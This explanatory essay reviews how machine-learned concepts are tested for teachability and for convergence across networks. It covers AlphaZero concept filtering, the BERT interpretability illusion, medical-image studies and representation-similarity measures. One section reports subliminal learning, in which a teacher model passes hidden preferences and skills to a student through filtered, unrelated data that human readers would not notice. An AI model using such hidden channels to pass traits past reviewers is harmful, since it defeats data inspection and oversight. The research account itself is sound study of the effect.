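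Participants also described the strategy in different ways. One wrote that you should take a loss on each of the first three moves, and another kept losing until a thick green link appeared. The annotators rightly counted both as accepting losses. On a puzzle that required four losses, though, only the first player would stop too early.

Brinkmann and colleagues excluded about 9% of the puzzles they generated, because always taking the largest immediate reward beat always taking a loss on them. Puzzles of this kind had confused people in a pilot, but they would also distinguish the rule "take every loss you are offered" from "take a loss when it will pay off". The exclusion hardly matters for the study's own question, which was whether a machine's discovery can spread and persist among people. But it means that the results cannot show how much of the machine's strategy people acquired beyond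 the rule of taking every loss.

### False patterns in top examples

The researchers who used reward networks at least knew what they were teaching. In interpretability research, people often have to work out what a neuron or vector represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this method can produce convincing but wrong answers. When they ran questions from Quora through BERT, an early Google language model, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events with dates, and when they used sentences from novels, the top examples were about characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

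Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activation space. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in a vector's top examples is very weak evidence that the vector represents one.

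Most of these patterns were real. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places sentences with similar meanings near each other, and that sentences from each source occupy their own region. So for any direction, the highest-scoring sentences from one source tend to be close together. Annotators also imagined some patterns, since some reported almost three times as many per set as others.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words examined, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common along the neuron's direction in all four collections of text. Such a trend would appear by chance in one collection 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never. In any single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed a trend, so most trends appeared in some collections but not all.

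A person who studied neuron 221's top sentences from Quora would learn to recognise questions about songs, and would then pass a test made of more top sentences from Quora. Testing them on sentences from Wikipedia and novels would show whether they had learned the network's concept. People could probably pass the Quora test for many random vectors too, so researchers should teach and test some random vectors in the same way as the real ones. If people learn the random vectors just as well, their success with the real ones is little evidence about the network.

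Later researchers have tried to explain or reduce the problem but have not eliminated it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting patterns to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that help predict one particular next word, which should be less prone to the illusion. It also takes each neuron's top examples from at least two kinds of text, but acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if it responded strongly in only one kind, such as ordinary prose.

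### Eyes and tumours

Doctors are natural subjects for teaching tests because networks can detect things in medical images that doctors don't look for. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, for instance, which eye specialists cannot do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on this task and used visualisations of its decisions to propose 14 differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in 100 new images, and five of those held up again in another 400. For example, male eyes had more branches in their blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

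They then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. In the test, participants saw 100 pairs of images and picked the male eye in each. Both groups scored about 52% before the lesson, which is no better than chance, and 66% after it.

The signs are real, because the researchers checked them against new eyes, but it is less clear that the network uses them. People found them by looking at visualisations, and the network could rely on something else that occurs in the same parts of the image. Delavari and colleagues note that people became about as accurate as the network, which they see as consistent with people having learned everything the researchers extracted from it. The network would have picked the male eye in 66% of pairs on one of its test sets and 73%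 on the other. But a person and a network can be equally accurate and still judge many pairs differently. If each is right on 66% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they agree on only 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%. Comparing their answers pair by pair would be more informative.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, compared people's answers with a machine's labels item by item. They had trained a system to predict patients' survival from images of tumour tissue. To find out what it responded to, they used a different image model to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups. The patches with the highest predicted risk fell into a group that showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. Five of the researchers, two of them pathologists, studied 50 patches from this group and practised on another 50 with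 feedback. They then judged whether each of 200 new patches belonged to the group, and were right on 87.0% to 95.5% of them.

People could get these high scores by using a different rule from the model's. Half of the test patches came from the group and half at random from everything else. Someone who accepted any patch with fat beside tumour cells might accept all 100 patches from the group and wrongly accept 10 to 20 of the 100 others, scoring 90% to 95%. A harder test would use patches with fat beside tumour cells that the model had put in a different group.

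Pathologists had separately defined a very similar sign, direct contact between tumour and fat cells. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review of studies of that sign, reports that it overlaps substantially with the machine-derived feature. But pathologists record their sign as present or absent, while more of the machine-derived feature goes with higher risk. A person who had learned only "present or absent" would still judge most single patches correctly. A tester could expose the difference by showing two tumours that both have the feature, one with much more of it, and asking which has the higher score. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* notes that the feature began as a pattern in the model's groups and that people described it afterwards. Their description may therefore also be a substitute for the network's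 concept.

### When a learnable concept fails the test

If people fail a teaching test, the concept may be beyond them, but the examples may also have been poor, the time too short or the learners badly chosen.

In several pilots for the reward network experiment, most with about ten people, many participants failed to learn the machine's strategy. In the first pilot, people could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. In the next, the researchers allowed more time and explained the strategy in writing, and four of ten people learned it. Only two of ten learned it from a more intensive lesson with more practice. Most people learned the strategy once the researchers simplified the puzzles and increased its advantage in points, but some could then find it without a teacher. After several more changes, nine of 20 people in the last pilot imitated it without error.

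A tester who had stopped after the third pilot might have concluded that people can't learn to accept early losses. But that pilot and the final version aren't fully comparable, because the researchers changed the puzzles as well as the lessons. When the best strategy required an exact number of large losses, people struggled to learn it in the time available. The final version only required them to take any loss on offer, so part of the improvement came from teaching an easier strategy.

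Sometimes people struggle to learn a concept because no one has told them which feature to look for. Delavari and colleagues describe an older study of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, a skill that was thought to take long experience. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, novices quickly did as well as professionals. The grandmasters were not told what feature to look for.

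Explanations are not always necessary, however. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) reports that people without medical training learned to detect certain patterns of cancer in mammograms using only the images and feedback on their answers.

The right learners are also hard to identify. The chess study relied on world champions, but in the retinal study, the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage over novices, and they did slightly worse during practice. In the tumour study, the two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%, while the other three participants scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. Both medical tasks involved a few describable visual signs, so expertise may matter more in chess, where a player has to calculate what follows from a move.

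*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. These tasks differ between learners, so a fixed set of examples will suit some people badly. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that assesses what a chess player already understands and designs puzzles to match. If people still failed after such lessons, that would be stronger evidence that the concept is hard to learn than failure with fixed examples, though a better teacher might still succeed.

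### Better tests

To write diagnostic items, a tester needs some idea of which substitute rules people will adopt. The learners' notes are a good place to start. If a participant writes "take three losses, then collect", the tester can look for puzzles on which that rule fails. If learners can't say what they are doing, the tester can fit simple rules to their answers and look for cases where the best-fitting rule gives a different answer from the network. Examples from a new source are also useful, as the sentences from Wikipedia and novels were for BERT.

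A comparison group that gets the same amount of teaching about something unrelated can show how much of an improvement comes from practice or from a change of attitude, such as the grandmasters' possible new trust in strange moves. Diagnostic items do not show this. The human-only populations were close to such a group, because they had the same kind of lesson from players who mostly lacked the strategy. The retinal study had no comparison group. Its participants got no feedback during the tests and began at chance, so practice alone probably did not produce the whole gain of 14 percentage points, but a group taught irrelevant signs would show whether it did.

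The ophthalmologists were right on 74% of the practice pairs and the novices on 80%, but both groups scored 66% on the test that followed. Delavari and colleagues suggest that some of the learning may not have lasted beyond the practice session. The practice pairs may also have been easier, and participants no longer had feedback to guide them during the test. A second test a week or a month later would help show whether they had gained a lasting ability or only adjusted briefly. A low score on that test would be ambiguous, however, because people also forget things they once understood. None of the three studies of reward networks, retinas and tumours reports a delayed test.

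The most direct check is to ask learners to predict the concept's value, as in the imaginary lesson on chess concept 23. Kim and colleagues treat a concept as a function that assigns a value to an input, or to an input and the model's response to it, so the tester can compare the learner's answer with that value. In the tumour study, learners took this kind of test when they said whether each patch belonged to the group. In the chess study, players were tested on the concept only indirectly, by being asked for the best move. Since AlphaZero's concept vectors assign a score to any line of play, researchers could instead show players two lines and ask which scores higher.

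This works only if the tester can compute f. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether people improve at a task that the concept should help with, for instance by checking whether a player's chess rating rises. But ratings rise for many reasons, so the improvement may again have other causes.

Even when f is available, recognising a concept and using it are different skills. A grandmaster might learn to pick out the lines that score highly on a vector and still play no better, or might find more of AlphaZero's moves without being able to pick out those lines. Researchers could give the same players both tasks before and after the lesson. If players find more of the moves because they learned the concept, those who improve most at picking out the lines should also improve most at finding the moves.

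## Does teaching a concept to another network show that people could learn it?

Schut and colleagues had far more candidate concepts than four grandmasters could study, so they first taught each concept to a network, or machine student. If the machine student learns a concept from examples, people might be able to as well, but networks can also learn from examples in ways that people can't.

### How the AlphaZero filter works

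Schut and colleagues first collected prototypes of a concept and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. They then needed a student that understood chess but did not know the concept. A new network would not do, because a small set of puzzles is not enough to learn chess from. Instead, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero's own network, from partway through its training. The final network was the teacher. To estimate whether a student already knew the concept, they measured how often it agreed with the teacher:

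overlap = (1/N) × Σ 1[argmax πₛ(x) = argmax πₜ(x)]

Here πₛ(x) and πₜ(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each move in position x, and argmax is the most probable move. The bracket is 1 if the two networks prefer the same move and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the N test prototypes. The researchers chose the latest version of the network with an overlap below 0.2, so it shared the teacher's first choice in fewer than one in five positions.

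They then trained the student to reduce this loss on the training prototypes:

loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)), where KL(p, q) = Σ p(m) log(p(m)/q(m))

The second sum runs over the possible moves m. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.63. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to 0.03. The student therefore learns how the teacher rates every move, including the ones the teacher doesn't choose.

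Finally, the researchers measured the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student had not trained on. In the published examples, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher about as often as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

Almost any lesson from a stronger player might raise the student's score, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions. However, the students trained on prototypes also outperformed them on random positions. So prototypes seem to be better teaching material in general, and only part of their advantage may be specific to the concept.

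One possible reason is that the researchers picked a student that disagreed with the teacher on most of the concept's positions. The student probably agreed with the teacher more often on random positions, so it would have had less to correct there. A stricter comparison would teach the student using prototypes of a different concept on which it disagreed with the teacher equally often.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, leaving about 24 out of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty filter then reduced those to 17 or 18. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to their rule for choosing the student, so that figure may not be the share of concepts that a student tried and failed to learn.

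### What passing the filter establishes

The filter resembles a teaching test, but the learner is a network, not a person. It also resembles an agreement test, since two networks end up choosing the same moves, but the student did not reach those moves independently. The student is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same design, starting values and training up to that point, and it then trained on the teacher's answers. Its success does not show that a separate training run would produce the concept.

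A pass shows that the examples carry information that this kind of learner can use. The teacher's choices on some prototypes help the student predict the teacher's choices on others, which would not happen if the positions had nothing in common. The filter is therefore useful for removing vectors that fit only one position. A pass also helps to interpret a person's failure to learn the concept, because it shows that the examples contained something to learn.

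The grandmasters and the machine student also learned from different material. The student got a probability for every move, while the grandmasters got only a few puzzles, with lines of play showing what happens several moves later. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* acknowledges that teaching another AI agent may be inherently different from teaching people, and lists this as one factor that may have affected the grandmasters' scores.

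The chess study can't show how well the filter predicts human learning, because every concept the grandmasters saw had passed it. To find out, researchers could teach people some rejected concepts as well, without telling them which were which. If people learned the rejected concepts equally well, the filter would be discarding concepts they could have used.

### When two networks invent a code

Networks can also teach each other with examples that make no sense to people. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), a teacher network chooses examples of a concept and a student network guesses the concept from them. If both networks train together, they can settle on any code that works. The teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog", as long as the student learned to read it that way. Researchers in machine teaching call such codes "coding tricks".

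Milli and colleagues trained the student before the teacher instead of training them together. The student learned from random examples of each concept, and they then kept it fixed while they trained the teacher to choose examples for it. Because the student had already learned to expect dogs as examples of "dog", the teacher could no longer use a giraffe to convey "dog". When the concept was a rectangle and the examples were two points, the teacher learned to give points near opposite corners, as people tend to do. With joint training, the points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

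In another task, the concepts were properties of shapes, such as "red". The two examples in a good pair share only the required property, like a large red square without a border and a small red circle with a border. The teacher chose such a pair 87% of the time after the two-step training and never after joint training. Random pairs met the standard 36% of the time. Training the student on random examples first and then training both networks together did not help, so keeping the student fixed was important.

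Milli and colleagues then gave the teacher's examples to people. On the shapes task, 40 people who saw these examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random examples. Half of the new images belonged to the concept, so guessing would get 50% right. In a harder task, each concept was a pair of typical line lengths, and people had to judge five new lines correctly to succeed on a concept. The 30 people who saw the teacher's examples succeeded on 18% of the concepts, compared with 8% for the 30 who saw random examples.

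Both differences were statistically significant, but the one on shapes was small. Nobody gave the jointly trained examples to people, so the experiments show only that the two-step examples were better than random ones. People scored low on line lengths, apparently because many assumed that any length between the two examples belonged to the concept. The student network did not make this mistake, because all the concepts in its training had two typical lengths. Sensible examples can therefore fail to teach people a concept if they lack an assumption that the student network has.

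AlphaZero and its student could not develop a shared code, because the concept vector determined the prototypes and AlphaZero did not change while the student was learning. But the student already shared much of AlphaZero's training, so it may also have had assumptions that people lack.

### Lessons in unrelated data

A teacher and student can also share a code that nobody trained them to use. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their original experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model but did not receive the instruction. After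 training, it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

The strength of the effect depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that had a preference for cats. The students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all their weights, and 87% of the time when it could change them only through a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on such adapters, but Feng and colleagues got strong transfer without one when they used 500,000 sequences.

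A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point can make this possible. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ after it acquires the trait, where Δ is small. For any input x, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on the output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

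Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. That is true even if x is a sequence of numbers and the trait is a love of owls. If the student starts with different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical account of this kind and found no transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) have since shown that transfer does not require a common starting point, although having one makes a large difference when students are trained on numbers. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students, whose numbers came from a model without the bias. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student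 did, and the median gain among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of language models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
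| One from Pythia, one from OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between models is weaker because a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model.

The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. The student wrote ordinary text and trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student came from the same model. Much of the preference passed through the probabilities of the animals' names. The text did not mention the animals, so someone who read only the text would have missed this information.

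People may be able to find a signal through analysis even if they miss it when reading. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers, and 40–92% of the preference still transferred. A person could therefore find part of the signal by counting. In OLMo, only 5–36% transferred. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a preference passed between different models through ordinary prose, and note that people could often find traces of it when they looked closely.

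### Skills that pass between copies

A favourite animal is very different from a chess concept, so it matters whether skills can pass through unrelated data too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, with any text about counting letters or spelling removed. In the most successful version, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

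They repeated the experiment with a student from a different base model, which learned nothing from the answers. It counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training on counting raised the same model's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher network on an arbitrary mathematical function that turns four numbers into four others. They then trained students on the teacher's lists of words and answers to general instructions, none of which contained digits. One student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The predictions of another student, which was trained only on the words the teacher wrote,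 explained none of the variation. A person who read those lists would presumably learn nothing about the function either.

### Was AlphaZero's student a special case?

AlphaZero's student shared a starting point with its teacher and learned from the teacher's probabilities, both of which helped in these experiments. It may therefore have learned from its lessons more easily than an unrelated network or a person could. This is an inference, because none of the papers on subliminal learning discusses AlphaZero's student.

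The two cases differ in that the chess lessons were about the concept and their moves were visible, so the student did not need a hidden signal to improve. The calculation above also assumes that teacher and student differ only slightly, while AlphaZero's final network had trained for much longer than its student. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that the student's success predicts human success, but it does not show that the student used a hidden signal.

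Sharing a training history with the teacher does not guarantee that a student will learn, either. Tang and colleagues took teachers and students from different stages of the same model's training. Students from early stages picked up little of a teacher's preference, even when the same teacher passed it on well to students from later stages. If chess concepts behave similarly, a concept could fail the AlphaZero filter because the student came from too early a stage.

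Researchers could use several students to check whether a concept's examples depend on a private code between networks. For example, a version from one of McGrath and colleagues' four training runs could learn from the final network of another. Researchers could also give some students only the chosen moves, without the probabilities of the other moves. If an unrelated student learned the concept from the moves alone, its examples would be less likely to depend on such a code. People might still be unable to learn the concept, for example because it requires too much calculation.

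### When the student learns something people already know

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also taught one network's concepts to another, but people already understood these concepts. The paper studied NeuroSAT, a network that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is false", and the goal is to choose values that satisfy every clause.

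One of NeuroSAT's concepts is support. A variable supports a clause if it is the only variable that satisfies the clause. If x, y and z are all true, x supports the clause above. Changing a variable breaks every clause it supports, so a variable with a lot of support probably has the right value already. People had used this idea in their own methods long before NeuroSAT. Shoham and colleagues found that NeuroSAT's activations tracked support, but less accurately when it failed to solve a puzzle.

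Shoham and colleagues then built a simpler student with 91% fewer adjustable numbers. It could not learn when trained the usual way, to predict whether a puzzle has a solution. When they trained it to reproduce a compressed version of NeuroSAT's activations instead, it solved puzzles as well as NeuroSAT did. They take this as evidence that the concepts are teachable. But the student learned by copying NeuroSAT's internal state, which is even less like a human lesson than learning from AlphaZero's move probabilities.

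The evidence that people can understand these concepts comes from comparing them with known methods. Shoham and colleagues could describe what NeuroSAT was doing as a textbook algorithm, and they used one of its concepts to make an older method about 1.5 times faster. A student network could have copied NeuroSAT's activations just as well even if nobody had recognised anything in them.

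## How is agreement between networks measured?

The networks in an agreement test learn separately, unlike a machine student and its teacher. Neuron 5 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore usually give both networks the same inputs and compare how their responses vary from one input to the next.

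Researchers measure agreement between networks in two ways. They can compare whole representations, meaning all the activations in a layer, which gives a single number for a pair of networks. They can also take one feature, such as a concept vector, and look for its counterpart in other networks. Only the second method tests an individual concept, but much of the best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing whole representations.

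### Comparing whole representations

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of similarities. Take m inputs and record each network's activations for them, minus that network's average. For each pair of inputs i and j, multiply their activation lists together number by number and add up the results. This gives a table with entries aᵢⱼ for network A and another with entries bᵢⱼ for network B. CKA is the cosine between the tables:

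CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / (√Σ aᵢⱼ² × √Σ bᵢⱼ²)

The agreement score is 1 if one network's activations are a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two sets of activations have nothing in common.

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs each network places closest together, ignoring the sizes of the similarities. For each input, one lists the k inputs with the closest activations in network A, makes the same list for network B, and calculates the share of entries that the lists have in common. The score is the average share over all inputs.

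The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each network has a single neuron, with these activations for six photographs:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Truck 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck 2 | 101 | 103 |
| Truck 3 | 103 | 101 |

CKA is 0.999, because the gap between cats and trucks dominates both tables. But no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0. If the small differences among the cats in network A represent fur length, network B does not represent fur length in the same way, but this hardly affects CKA. Two networks may also share one concept exactly and still have a low CKA because everything else about them differs. Neither a high nor a low CKA between whole representations can therefore show whether a particular concept recurs.

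### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks approach one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Their evidence came from comparing whole representations. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the activations were more alike in more capable models.

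More capable models are usually larger, however, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise the scores. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, CKA does not fall to zero. According to a formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), its average becomes

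√(d₁d₂) / (m − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which each network's activations vary. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, two networks that each vary in 50 directions get an average CKA of 0.05 by chance, and two that vary in 500 directions get 0.49. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(m − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the networks are.

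Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole search for the best layers after each shuffle. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then replaced each original score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with 0 if s was below t. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge mainly on which inputs are close to each other, and named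 this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The threshold t comes from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best match. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The original score rises with size, but the corrected one falls from 0.25 to 0.17. To see how often this happens, Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with language models from four families. The table shows the average correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, using the best pair of layers.

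| Language model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

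This is a good objection to the evidence against global convergence, but it is not strong evidence for such convergence. Two of the model families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on how one prepares the activations. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ models, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when extreme values were clipped, as Huh and colleagues did, but fell when they were not. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which all sides accept, may depend on a technical choice.

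*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a third reading, based on two differences between CKA and neighbour overlap. CKA is global and depends on the sizes of similarities, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close. To separate these differences, the paper adds a global measure that does not compare the distances themselves. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. This overlap also rose with capability after correction.

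They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the lengths in the two networks, on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. Stricter settings weakened the trend for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

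The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the overlap between minimum spanning trees is mostly another measure of local agreement. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. In nearly all pairs, the two models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but no trend with size was established.

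Even local agreement depends on how many images are compared. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, the median overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so the test measures agreement on finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2.3 times the chance level to 14 times. The models agree on few of the finest distinctions, though on far more than unrelated models would. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, instead took a similar fall as a sign that models share only coarse structure.

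### Finding one feature in many networks

Testing a single concept requires a list of features from each network and a rule for matching them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) listed and matched the features of 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. Their universality score measures how consistently a feature of one network reappears in the others.

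For each network, they first calculated how similar every pair of photographs is:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The activations for photographs i and j are zᵢ and zⱼ, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The values lie between 0 and 1. They then looked for 50 features that together explain the similarities:

Sᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

The number wᵢ₁ is photograph i's score on feature 1. Two photographs are similar if they score highly on the same features, as two photographs of dogs might on an "animal" feature. Scores can't be negative, so a feature can only add to the similarity between photographs. Each feature is a list of 22,248 scores, one for each photograph, so features from networks of any size or design can be compared directly.

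For two such lists w and w′, the measure of agreement is the squared cosine, (w·w′)² / (‖w‖²‖w′‖²). It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive score on both. Suppose networks A and B have three features each, with these squared cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If each feature of A can take its best match, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A2 scores 0.70. One-to-one matching allows each feature of B only one partner and chooses the pairs with the highest total score. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.10, so A2 scores only 0.20. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would give a total of at most 0.89.

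Suppose feature A1 in network A stands for dogs, A2 stands for wolves, and B1 in network B stands for both. Best-match scoring gives A2 credit because B has a feature that covers wolves. One-to-one matching gives it little credit because B has no separate feature for them. Mahner and colleagues chose one-to-one matching because they wanted to know whether the same individual feature recurs. The choice made little difference overall in their data. With best matches, 43% of the features in the network being searched were never matched to any feature, but the two methods ranked features almost identically, and best-match scores were only 0.012 higher on average. The choice could still affect a particular feature's score as much as it affects A2's.

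The scores also need a correction for chance, because two lists without negative numbers overlap at least slightly whenever both have a positive number in the same position. Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in the other network 1,000 times, repeated the matching each time, and took as a cutoff the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then used this cutoff to rescale the original score with the formula that Gröger and colleagues used. If the cutoff is 0.10 for all three features in the example, their scores become 0.79, 0.11 and 0. A feature's universality score is the average of its corrected scores over all the other networks.

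The highest universality score was 0.54. This is higher than it sounds, because even repeated extractions from one network had a median agreement of only 0.84, and separate training runs of the same design would probably agree less. The average also does not show how agreement is spread across networks. A feature could score 0.5 because half the networks have an exact copy and the rest have nothing like it, or because every network has a rough version. Its separate scores are therefore also needed to tell whether a concept is common.

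### The extraction method affects the result

A universality score depends on the method used to extract the feature. Mahner and colleagues' method starts from similarities between photographs, so a concept that hardly changes those similarities will probably not appear among the 50 features, even if the network depends on it for some decision. The method also can't separate concepts that a network represents in overlapping directions.

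The same activations can fit different sets of concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example. A network has two possible states, u and v, which occur equally often. One explanation is that two concepts, c and d, are equally common, and c always produces u while d always produces v. Another is that concept a is present three-quarters of the time and concept b the rest, where a produces u two-thirds of the time and v one-third, and b always produces v. Then u still occurs ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time. But if someone observes v, the concept is certainly d under the first explanation and equally likely to be a or b under the second. More data on how often u and v occur can't distinguish the two explanations, so the researcher has to add an assumption about what concepts are like.

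Sparse autoencoders, a popular extraction tool for language models, assume that only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations h from a large collection of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

For any input, most of the strengths f₁, …, fₙ are zero. Each direction d is a candidate concept vector. The autoencoder starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Ideally, the seed would not affect which concepts the autoencoder finds.

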